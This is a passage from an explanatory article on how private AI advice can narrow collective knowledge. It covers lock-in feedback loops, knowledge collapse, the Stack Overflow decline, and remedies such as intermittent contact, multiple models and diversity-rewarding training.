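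Small drifts in an adviser's estimates add up over repeated rounds. If the AI in the three clinicians' example (with r and b at 0.5) raised its estimate by an extra 0.1 days in each round, the group's estimate would keep rising by 0.05 days a round without settling, and eventually the clinicians' original observations would hardly matter. Dhayalkar found something similar in simulations of 10,000 AI agents based on the measured exchanges. With four of the eight models, the agents mostly came to believe false claims, and the shape of the network made almost no difference. This suggests that a slight, constant bias in an adviser could matter more in the long run than who is connected to whom, although no people took part and the largest model had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

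### Can new evidence break the loop?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, present a model in which a steady supply of new evidence sometimes fails to correct a group's mistakes. They use "lock-in" for a state in which a belief becomes dominant and persists, while the alternatives fade away.

In their model, users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each user makes a new measurement with some random error, then tells the AI their current estimate and how sure they are of it. The AI combines these reports and gives everyone the result. Each user then combines that result with their own measurements as if it were independent evidence. But the AI's answer includes what the user told it earlier, so the user counts the same measurements twice. They then report their increased confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone.

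Trust determines how much of each report's stated confidence the listener accepts. If the AI's trust in each user is $\lambda_1$, each user's trust in the AI is $\lambda_2$, and there are n users, the group is certain to miss the truth when

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

and certain to approach it otherwise.

Suppose there are 100 users and both levels of trust are 0.2. A measurement that one user counts with a weight of 1 enters the AI's estimate with a weight of 0.2. Each of the 100 users then takes it from the AI with a weight of 0.04, so together they give it a weight of 4. After another trip round the loop the weight is 16, and after ten trips it is more than a million. A new measurement starts with a weight of only 1, so it has almost no effect. The group becomes extremely confident in whatever its first few measurements happened to suggest.

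If $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is 0.5, each repetition of a measurement has half the weight of the one before, and the weights add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. In the long run, every measurement counts about double, whether it came early or late, and the average still approaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold with 15 simulated runs at each of several settings. At 0.9 the runs converged towards the true value, while at 1.1 every run converged on a false one.

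With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both levels of trust exceed 0.1. With a billion users, that threshold falls to about 0.00003. Such a low threshold is a reason not to apply the formula literally to a large population. The formula assumes that the AI accepts the same fraction of each user's confidence however many users there are, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI instead divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, $n\lambda_1$ would be 1, and lock-in would require $\lambda_2$ to be above 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI's estimate more than their own. Some probably do, especially on subjects they know little about, but this is a much stronger condition than the one in the original formula.

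The double counting also depends on users not realizing that the AI has learned from them. If clinicians knew that an AI's opinion came mainly from clinicians like themselves, they could discount it. But they can rarely find out, because an AI's answer doesn't usually show how much of it came from trials and how much from people repeating an earlier AI.

Qiu and colleagues argue that fitting the AI to each user's opinions would keep the loop but split one large echo chamber into many small ones. But their formula suggests that the small ones are harder to lock, because with a single user the product of the two levels of trust must exceed 1 for lock-in to occur.

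Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a language model. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum. It also played an authority that the 100 believed to be an expert, although its only information came from them. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down. Opinions started in two camps, and after 200 rounds they were almost identical. The question had no correct answer, so the simulation shows a loss of variety but not a drift into error. AI agents may also give in to an authority more readily than people would.

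Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. In other cases variety rose over time, and they think this may be because people were learning to use the models in more ways. The feedback loop would produce such drops, but narrower conversations are only weak evidence about what people believe and no evidence about whether those beliefs are false.

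### Narrowing from one generation to the next

A group can also lose knowledge without coming to believe anything false. The researcher Andrew Peterson introduced the term "knowledge collapse" for a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). *Doom Researching* (2026) summarizes the mechanism. Language models tend to produce what is most typical of their training data, so people who rely on them mostly see typical ideas and write about those. Their writing then becomes training data for the next model, which has an even narrower range.

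A calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 10% of what clinicians write about a drug mentions a rare side effect, and an AI mentions it only 80% as often as its training data does. AI and clinicians each write half of all new text on the drug, and clinicians mention the side effect as often as the text they have read does. Each generation of text then contains 90% as many mentions as the one before. After ten generations, only 3.5% of the text mentions the side effect, and eventually none does.

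If the clinicians' half is instead based on their own patients, and 10% of it always mentions the side effect, the share in all new text falls only to 8.3% and stays there. Whether knowledge collapses therefore depends less on how much text AI writes than on whether people keep observing the world for themselves. The loop would become more dangerous if private advice gave them less reason to do so. *Narrowing the Horizon* also points out that asking an AI is becoming easier than using alternatives such as libraries, so knowledge might survive in books but still drop out of use.

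Models can also learn directly from text that other models wrote. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) treats this as a second channel of copying, alongside people's copying from models. Such training can make a model worse, which is called model collapse. The paper cites research in which repeatedly training a model on its own answers could improve it, and other research in which the same practice gradually narrowed what the model could represent.

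Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several models slows this decline. They trained either one model on a fixed collection of Wikipedia text or 2, 4 or 16 models on separate, equal parts of it. The models then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, divided equally among the models and used to train them again. They repeated this for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they had not trained on.

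The single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it got much worse as the rounds went on. The 16 models started badly, since each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best, but the best number rose with the number of rounds. It was one over the first two or three rounds, and it was still rising when Hodel and West extended one version of the experiment to 20 rounds. With models almost three times as large, the single model collapsed faster, and the best number over ten rounds was 16, the largest number tested.

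Hodel and West suggest two reasons. A model has little to learn from text it wrote itself, but the same text may contain something new for a model with different training. And once the text has become poor, a model that trains on less of it is damaged less. Zollman's networks show a similar trade-off, in which separation hurts a group at first but protects it later.

The models in the experiment differed greatly from the AI systems people use. They had at most 355 million parameters, and in the main version they received no new human writing after the start. When Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the generated text with real text in every round, performance improved, especially for the single model, though the best number of models hardly changed. They also made the models varied by giving each one different data. Commercial models that have learned from much the same text, and make many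 of the same mistakes, would probably provide less protection than the same number of models trained on different data.

No people took part either, so the experiment tested only the models' half of the loop. Measurements of commercial models have not shown a steady narrowing so far. In Wright and colleagues' comparison, newer models mostly stated a wider range of claims than older ones, even though AI-written text online had been growing.

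## What private advice removes from shared knowledge

A sparse network helps a group only if somebody keeps testing and the results eventually reach the others, as they did on the ring of eight clinicians. Private advice can interfere with both the testing and the sharing.

Suppose a clinician asks on a public forum why patients on a new treatment develop a rash. The question and the replies stay there for others to find. The question itself is also evidence. If twenty clinicians post it in one month, readers may suspect a side effect. If the same twenty ask an AI instead, each may get a good answer, but none of them learns about the other nineteen. Only the company that runs the AI could notice the pattern.

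A good answer from an AI also gives the clinician less reason to investigate. Because testing is a public good, much of what clinicians contribute to shared knowledge is a by-product of solving their own patients' problems. If an AI solves those problems for them, they may not produce that knowledge.

### A model of effort and shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model around this by-product. A good decision in the model requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as what is particular about this patient. Each generation of clinicians inherits a stock of general knowledge, whose precision is X. Each clinician then chooses how much effort, e, to put into learning about their own patient. The precision of what they know about the patient is

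$$Y=\sigma^{-2}+\lambda_I e+\tau_A$$

Here $\sigma^{-2}$ is what they would know without trying, $\lambda_I$ is how much their effort teaches them, and $\tau_A$ is the precision of the AI's advice about the patient. If G(X) and G(Y) are the chances that they are right about the disease and about the patient, their expected payoff is

$$U=\Delta_G\,G(X)+\Delta_X\,G(X)\,G(Y)-\frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

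The first term is the value of general knowledge alone, the second is the extra value of being right about both the disease and the patient, and the third is the cost of effort. There is no term for knowledge of the patient alone because, in the model, this is worthless to someone who does not understand the disease.

Clinicians increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

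$$\Delta_X\,G(X)\,\lambda_I\,g(Y)=e^{\alpha-1}$$

where g is the slope of G. General knowledge encourages effort, since learning about a patient pays off more for someone who understands the disease. Good AI advice discourages it, because someone who already knows a lot about the patient gains less from learning more.

The same effort also teaches each clinician a little about the disease, and the community pools these small lessons for the next generation:

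$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+\lambda_G I e_t}+\Sigma^2$$

$I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $\lambda_G$ is how much general knowledge their effort produces, and $\Sigma^2$ is how fast the world changes. New diseases and treatments make old knowledge less useful, so the stock of general knowledge shrinks unless people add to it. But each person's contribution is too small to affect their own decisions, so nobody considers that contribution when choosing how hard to work.

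### How general knowledge can vanish

A numerical example shows what happens as the AI improves. Suppose a decision has value only if the clinician is right about both the disease and the patient, and a correct decision is worth 1. The table gives the long-run results for a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge. (The settings are $\Delta_G=0$, $\Delta_X=1$, $\alpha=1.2$, $\sigma^{-2}=0.5$, $\lambda_I=5$, $\lambda_G I=100$ and $\Sigma^2=0.25$.)

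| Chance of being right about the patient with no effort | Effort, compared with no AI | Chance of being right about the disease | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 100% | 94% | 0.61 |
| 71% | 50% | 92% | 0.68 |
| 80% | 20% | 88% | 0.71 |
| 84% | 5% | 79% | 0.66 |
| 86% | 1% | 63% | 0.54 |
| 87% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At first, the AI makes clinicians better off because they work less, decide better and lose only a little general knowledge. Beyond about 80%, further improvements in the advice help clinicians less than the resulting loss of general knowledge hurts them. Just above 86%, the community reaches a tipping point. General knowledge is still right about half the time at that point, but it then declines from one generation to the next until none is left.

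This sudden collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a tipping point can exist only if the elasticity is above 4, and in the table it is 5. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving its precision reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter of its former level, and also reduces the reward for effort by about 30%. With an elasticity of 5, people cut their effort to less than a fifth, which is too little to maintain even the smaller stock of knowledge. With an elasticity of 3, they would cut it only to about a third, and the stock would recover.

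An elasticity above 4 is high. At that level, a 10% fall in the reward would make people cut their effort by about a third or more. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate the actual elasticity. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) points out that mandatory training makes learning less sensitive to incentives, so the elasticity is probably lower in medicine.

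With an elasticity of 1 and the other settings unchanged, the results are much less alarming. An AI that brings clinicians to 86% without effort reduces their effort by 45%, but they are still right about the disease 94% of the time. They do best with an AI that brings them to about 96%. Compared with having no AI, they are still better off at 99% but worse off at 99.9%.

Total collapse also depends on the assumption that knowledge of the patient is worthless without general knowledge of the disease. If it had even a small value alone, some effort would always be worthwhile, and that effort would keep producing some general knowledge. The assumption seems too strong for many decisions. People benefit from drugs they do not understand, and a real AI can supply general knowledge about a disease as well as advice about the patient, while the AI in the basic model supplies only the advice.

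### The best accuracy, and why pooling helps

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the community's long-run payoff is highest at some limited level of AI accuracy. This is because better advice has diminishing returns, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm when less of it remains. In some settings the best level is zero, so any advice of this kind does harm in the long run.

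Better pooling, in contrast, always helps. It gives the next generation more general knowledge from the same effort, which makes their effort more worthwhile. It also raises the accuracy that AI can reach before knowledge collapses, though only a little. If ten times as many clinicians pooled what they learned, the tipping point in the table would move from 86% to about 91%.

The paper derives a policy from these results, which is to ban such advice until general knowledge has recovered and then permanently cap its accuracy, at about 80% in the example. Adopting this policy on present evidence would be risky, because patients would immediately get worse advice, and with an elasticity of 1 the cap would leave clinicians worse off in the long run too.

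### What happened to Stack Overflow

Programmers have used the website Stack Overflow since 2008 to ask and answer technical questions in public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. The weekly count had already been falling by roughly 7,000 a year, so the decline became almost six times as fast.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four forums that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT, and two were forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Posting on Stack Overflow fell relative to these forums by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and was down 25% by the end.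 The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the other forums too.

Questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by different amounts. The earlier preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated that questions alone fell by little more than a tenth, with a margin of error that just included zero. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, and 26% fewer questions with an answer that the asker had accepted. These are before-and-after counts, so they include the decline already under way. But accepted answers are probably the most useful part of the record to later readers.

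The site lost good posts as well as bad ones. New posts received about as many upvotes and downvotes as earlier ones, and beginners and experts both posted less. Posting fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training data.

Larger changes appeared later. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI to classify the difficulty of 54,600 questions posted over five years. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics the site had already covered in depth.

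These figures are shares, so they do not show that the number of advanced questions rose. Since the advanced share grew 3.6-fold, the number rose only if the site still received more than about 28% as many questions as before.

Collective inquiry loses least when people stop posting easy questions on well-covered topics, since the site has probably answered them already. But software changes, and old answers go out of date, just as the model's general knowledge does. If nobody asks the easy questions about a new version, the site's answers will gradually come to describe software that people no longer use.

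### Why Reddit did not follow

In some places, people still ask one another for help. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, including legal and medical advice, with 90 hobby communities, such as one for knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The margin of error includes no change but excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

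They then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. The method often found large apparent effects at those dates too, because different types of community had been growing or shrinking at different rates for years. For example, communities for idle curiosity lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby ones after the release, but they had been losing about 18% a year long before it.

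Ibrahim and Zaki argue that such drift could account for every published estimate, including the one for Stack Overflow. Their evidence is weaker for Stack Overflow than for Reddit, because they measured drift between types of Reddit community, not between Stack Overflow and the four sites it was compared with. Drift also would not easily explain why a slow decline suddenly became six times as fast. But they are right that a comparison with other websites cannot rule out an unrelated event that affected only Stack Overflow.

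From 2021–2022 to 2024–2025, the number of posts in the advice communities rose 24% relative to the hobby communities. This increase is hard to interpret, because Google had meanwhile made a licensing deal with Reddit and added AI summaries to its search results. AI-written posts explain little of it, since their share rose only two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. It is less clear how much AI writing contributed to the replies, because the detection software Ibrahim and Zaki used missed much of what newer models produced.

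Subject matter does not seem to explain the difference between the two sites, because Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers either. They suggest that people also visit such communities for recognition and shared experience, which an AI cannot easily replace. If so, private advice would mainly threaten public records on sites where people want only the answer. A clinician looking up a dose wants only the answer, but one who wants to know how colleagues handled a difficult case may still ask them.

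### Do people with an AI investigate less?

People can keep finding things out even as a public forum declines. A programmer may solve a problem with ChatGPT, test the solution thoroughly and not write it up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, in a 2023 survey of 89,184 developers, those who used ChatGPT were less likely to visit Stack Overflow regularly or post there, even after accounting for experience, country and type of work. But this is a correlation, and it concerns the use of Stack Overflow, not how much people investigate overall.

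Few experiments test this directly. Batista and Griffiths's number-rule task comes closest, but the chatbot did harm through the examples it chose, and the experiment did not measure whether people tried less hard. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had more trouble remembering their own arguments. This suggests they put in less mental effort, but they were not trying to discover anything.

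The paper also cites evidence that AI can support human effort. A company's customer service staff did better when an AI gave them background information on the problem they were handling. This fits the model, in which general information makes people's own effort more valuable and only advice about the particular case replaces it.

Scientists do not seem to be working less. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time into more research. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests,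 and more often when the request needed greater expertise.

### More ideas than tests

The same survey suggests that AI has made it easier to think of hypotheses than to test them. About 41% of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data.

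A backlog can grow even while scientists run more tests. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a year and test all ten. If AI helps it think of fifteen and test twelve, its backlog grows by three a year even though it is learning more than before. The survey also has limits. It relies on scientists' own impressions, many of its authors work for Google, and its respondents came from online panels that may over-represent frequent AI users.

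The backlog makes the choice of what to test more important. A laboratory with fifteen ideas and time for twelve has to drop three, and if many laboratories ask the same AI which to drop, they may all neglect the same ones. Having more hypotheses will not protect a field from premature consensus if everybody tests the same few. The scientists in the survey reported a tilt towards safer questions, and Liao and colleagues found that scientists looking for a research direction often asked the AI to propose one.

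### What AI can add to shared knowledge

AI could also reduce the work of testing hypotheses. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes systems that write analysis code almost instantly and run numerical experiments. When a physical experiment is unavoidable, they can help design a more informative one by comparing earlier results with the proposed hypotheses. AI saves the most work when a computer can run the whole test. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratory automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work involving animals is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats checking the expected surge in AI-generated ideas as the most urgent problem for science funders.

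An AI can bring people published results that hardly anyone has read. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that its Gemini model found and extracted specific data from the most relevant of 200,000 papers within a day. For a clinician, one forgotten report of a successful trial could be more useful than many conversations with colleagues. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this counts as better pooling, which always helps. But when an AI improves both pooling and individual advice, knowledge in the model still disappears as the advice approaches perfection, unless pooling improves extremely fast. With the settings in the table, the number of people pooling their knowledge would have to grow about twelvefold for each additional unit of precision in the advice. Search also can't recover what nobody wrote down, so it will help less if people stop publishing what they learn.

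The strongest reply is that AI can produce new general knowledge itself, as it has with mathematical proofs, and is also contributing to experimental science. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in molecular biology by a system of 950 Claude agents. The article also reports the objection that AI should not be credited with such discoveries because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing range of tools. But who gets the credit doesn't affect shared knowledge as long as the result is published.

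When Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady supply of AI-generated knowledge to their model, general knowledge can no longer vanish. Better individual advice still reduces how much people contribute, so the total may rise or fall depending on how much the AI discovers. They expect AI to discover most where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof. But evidence on whether the new treatment works has to come from patients, and other clinicians can use it only if somebody reports the results.

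## Ways of giving and using advice that preserve variety

Sparse links, stubbornness, mild confirmation bias and deliberate exploration can all keep a group testing both treatments for longer, but they aren't all good policies. Philosophers of science who compared these mechanisms asked whether a real community could ethically adopt each one, and whether a better final answer would justify the harm caused while people kept using worse options. For habits people already have, such as stubbornness, they asked whether the habit was common and worth keeping.

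They advise against limiting communication in general, partly for the reasons that Rosenstock and colleagues gave and partly because it risks a lasting split. But they see a use for temporary separation. The four teams that produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked in isolation, each with its own method, and compared their images only at the end. Isolation limited the spread of mistakes between the teams, so the similarity of their images made them more confident in the result. Deliberately encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias seems too risky to these philosophers, because too much of either can split a community and both are hard to adjust.

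The most favoured policy is for research funders to give most of their money to promising ideas and a small part to unpopular ones. A few laboratories can then explore the unpopular ideas for everyone, and nobody has to hold a mistaken belief to keep those ideas under study. Funders could also hold lotteries among good proposals when experts reasonably disagree and accuracy matters more than speed. In medicine, doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. A divided profession can meet this condition by letting different researchers test the treatments they prefer, but one that already agrees may not be able to.

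They would also require companies to share their research. In one model, a group that reads everyone's results but keeps its own secret reaches the truth more often than the rest. The others see less evidence, so they spend longer testing inferior options. An AI company would have a similar advantage if it learned from clinicians' conversations which treatments worked but didn't publish this.

Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five influences on a group's accuracy, including the group's size, the strength of its members' starting beliefs and how they learn. Reducing the number of links between members was only one way to avoid premature consensus. Gains in accuracy often took a lot of resources.

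### Copying a better solution instead of the best

One easy way to keep variety is to change whom people copy. A simulation on NK landscapes compares two communities of 100 agents that face the same 20 decisions, start with the same strategies and have the same network. At regular intervals, agents in one community copy their best-performing neighbour, while agents in the other copy a randomly chosen neighbour that is doing better than they are. At other times, or if no neighbour is doing better, an agent in either community reverses one random decision and keeps the change if it helps.

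Across 1,000 runs at each setting, the community that copied the best led early and agreed sooner, but the community that copied at random usually ended up with better strategies. Copying the best brings everyone close to the same local peak, while random copying gives agents time to explore around several good strategies. The difference was largest in densely connected networks, where copying the best did much worse than in sparser ones and random copying did almost as well.

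The advantage was less reliable when agents copied in every round. Suppose two strategies are worth 0.6 and 0.7, and small changes would raise them to 0.8 and 0.9. Random copying keeps both in use, but if one agent finds the 0.8 version first, all the agents may switch to it before any of them finds the 0.9 version. Copying less often gives them time to find both improvements.

An AI could follow this rule by recommending any approach that has worked better than the user's own. The randomized AI in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation did something similar, but it helped only on highly modular problems. This was probably because it passed on half of a strategy without the half that made it work. The agents here, by contrast, copy whole strategies, so the parts always fit together.

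The random rule protects against premature consensus, and copying under it never leaves anyone worse off. However, the immediate gain is smaller and agreement comes later. In a mixed community, agents that copied the best did better early on and still benefited from what the others found, so individuals have little reason to follow the random rule. The rule also doesn't help when there are only two treatments, because at most one can be better than the one a clinician is using.

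### Answering before asking

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a figure they have already seen (the anchor). *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after some background information. On average, their estimates moved 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came afterwards. The anchors weren't AI advice, but the result suggests that people should think about a question before they ask an AI.

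*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models AI use by assuming that only people who see the AI's recommendation first are pulled towards it. The paper argues that any weighted average of two independent judgements is more accurate, on average, than either alone, but this is true only with suitable weights. If a person's error variance is 1 and the AI's is 0.25, an equal average has a variance of 0.31, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI 80% of the weight would reduce the variance to 0.20.

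Even people who answer first may rely heavily on the AI afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made their own assessment still gave the AI's advice about half the weight in their final estimates. Time pressure also appeared to increase the AI's influence.

Recording people's first answers therefore matters for a group. If 100 people with independent errors and the same variances as before all move halfway towards the AI's answer, each person's variance falls from 1 to 0.31. But the variance of the group's average rises from 0.01 to 0.065, because everyone now shares half of the AI's error. If they had written down their first answers, the group could average those instead, and each person could still use the advice for their own decision.

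The benefit is smaller if people already make similar mistakes. With a correlation of 0.1 between their first answers, the average of those answers has a variance of 0.109, and the average of the final answers does better, at 0.090. The best result, 0.076, comes from averaging the first answers and then adding the AI's answer once, with the right weight. (This assumes that the AI's error is independent of theirs.)

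*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure that would create such a record. An accountant would write down an estimate, the main evidence for it and a level of confidence before the software revealed the AI's answer. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make people cling to a wrong first answer.

Answering first takes extra time, and it helps mainly by reducing correlated error. It can't prevent premature consensus if most clinicians already favour the old treatment, because their first answers will favour it too.

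### Working apart and then comparing

People can also alternate between working alone and seeing one another's work. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested this with groups of three. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw one another's latest routes in every round. In others, they saw them every third round or never.

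| | Saw others every round | Saw others every third round | Never saw others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups' chance of finding the best route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Chance of finding the best route when people could reload their own best attempt | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

Groups with intermittent contact found the best route more often than those with constant contact, and their average route was just as good. Groups with no contact found the best route about as often as those with intermittent contact, but their average route was worse because people with poor routes had nobody to learn from. Even a group's leading member improved most when they saw others' routes after a period apart. Those routes were worse overall but contained correct sections that the leader had missed.

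A button that let people reload their own best attempt removed the advantage of intermittent contact. The button improved the average route, but people tried 20% to 30% fewer different routes. An AI that remembers a user's last solution and always starts from it might have a similar effect, though Bernstein and colleagues didn't test this.

Private AI advice already lets people work separately, but it doesn't bring them together to compare results. Medicine, for example, could add regular meetings at which clinicians report what they tried and what happened to their patients. This would address both premature consensus and the loss of shared evidence. But clinicians must also try different things between meetings, and they may not if they all consult the same model. Waiting for meetings would also delay the spread of good results, and clinicians would still have to report signs of serious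 harm immediately.

Bernstein and colleagues don't expect the benefit on simple problems, or on problems so irregular that part of a good solution is useless in another solution. Their participants also saw the exact length of every route, whereas a clinician with ten patients gets much less reliable feedback.

### Asking several models

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether more AI advisers improve people's decisions. In the first of two studies, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

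The participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average, and each AI was right 70% of the time. On the income task, people with three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. People with three AIs also did better than people with one on the dating predictions, but not significantly better on reoffending. People with five AIs were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any task.

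Disagreement among the AIs made people less likely to abandon a correct answer. When a participant was right and all three AIs were wrong, the participant kept the right answer 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. If one AI agreed with the participant, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. But disagreement also made people less likely to accept good advice. When a participant was wrong, they switched to the right answer 54% to 90% of the time if all three AIs gave it, and 31% to 46% of the time if one dissented.

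The AIs in Tsuchiya and Baba's study were small statistical models chosen because their predictions differed, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Leading chatbots share more of their mistakes with each other, so a user who asks several will less often get a dissenting answer that could keep the user from abandoning a correct judgement.

Asking several models can also make a group more uniform. If all the clinicians ask the same three models and follow the majority, they all get the same recommendation. Their recommendations would vary more if each clinician asked only one model and different clinicians used different ones. Suppose the new treatment is better and each of three models has a 69% chance of recommending it, with independent errors. The majority would then favor the old treatment 23% of the time, and nobody would test the new one. If a third of the clinicians used each model,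 there would be only a 3% chance that all three groups got the wrong recommendation.

Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 for three leading models. At that correlation, a standard statistical model of shared errors (the beta-binomial) gives about 30% and 17% instead. Dividing the clinicians between models still makes it more likely that somebody tests the new treatment, and following the majority barely improves individual accuracy. When errors are independent, however, dividing the clinicians means that each gets advice that is right 69% of the time instead of 77%. Models that learned from different groups of people, like the topic-specific AIs in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, might share fewer mistakes.

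### Getting several answers from one model

Kirsten and colleagues found that users can get more variety from a single model by asking for several answers at once, or for one after another in the same conversation. Troshin and Fokkens (2025) found in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* that such answers were comparable in quality to those produced by asking the same question repeatedly.

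*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random using those probabilities. This makes less typical answers available, though too much variety produces unhelpful ones. The probabilities may add little variety by themselves. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. For AIs that look up documents before answering, *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that simply adding such prompts gave unsatisfactory results.

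A varied list doesn't help a group if everyone chooses the first item. Picking at random would vary the clinicians' choices, but it could easily cause too much testing. Suppose an AI puts the chance that the new treatment is better at 40% and recommends it to 40% of the 300 clinicians. In a year, those 120 clinicians would give it to 1,200 patients, with an expected loss of 24 recoveries. In the original example, 100 patients were enough to settle the question, with an expected loss of two recoveries. A trial by ten clinicians would therefore have a much smaller expected loss, and their patients could give informed consent.

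Developers can also train models to give varied answers. Ordinary training often rewards a model for one correct answer, so the model learns to give the likeliest answer every time. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead rewarded a model for the number of correct answers in a set of K different ones. In one version, the model also stated its confidence in each answer, and the reward was

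$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $q_i$ is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The second term penalizes both confident mistakes and unnecessary doubt.

The researchers tested the method on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. Without the confidence ratings, training the model to give three diagnoses raised the average number of correct ones per set from 0.62 to 0.79. But its first diagnosis was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained to give one answer. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses caused the same loss of accuracy and raised the average number of correct ones only to 0.67. With the confidence ratings, the model's stated confidence in its first diagnosis closely matched how often that diagnosis was right.

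Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on what the clinician does next. A patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A clinician who sees both possibilities can order tests to distinguish them, while one who acts on the first diagnosis without testing would be better off with the more accurate model. If many clinicians see the same alternative and test for it, they are also less likely to all make the same mistake.

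Other work suggests that this loss is avoidable on some tasks. Puri and colleagues found that their method raised the accuracy of the first answer on programming problems from 29% to 49%. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that rewarding quality and variety together improved both, including on competition mathematics. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring some layers of a trained model to their state before its final training increased variety and kept the answers' precision high.

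However, a model rewarded only for variety can earn the reward with answers that are irrelevant or differ only superficially. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore gives credit for variety only when an answer meets a quality threshold. Such a threshold is easier to set for a programming task than for an untested treatment. If the AI underrates the treatment, the threshold may exclude an answer that the group needs to test.

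### Reporting rival theories and the support for each

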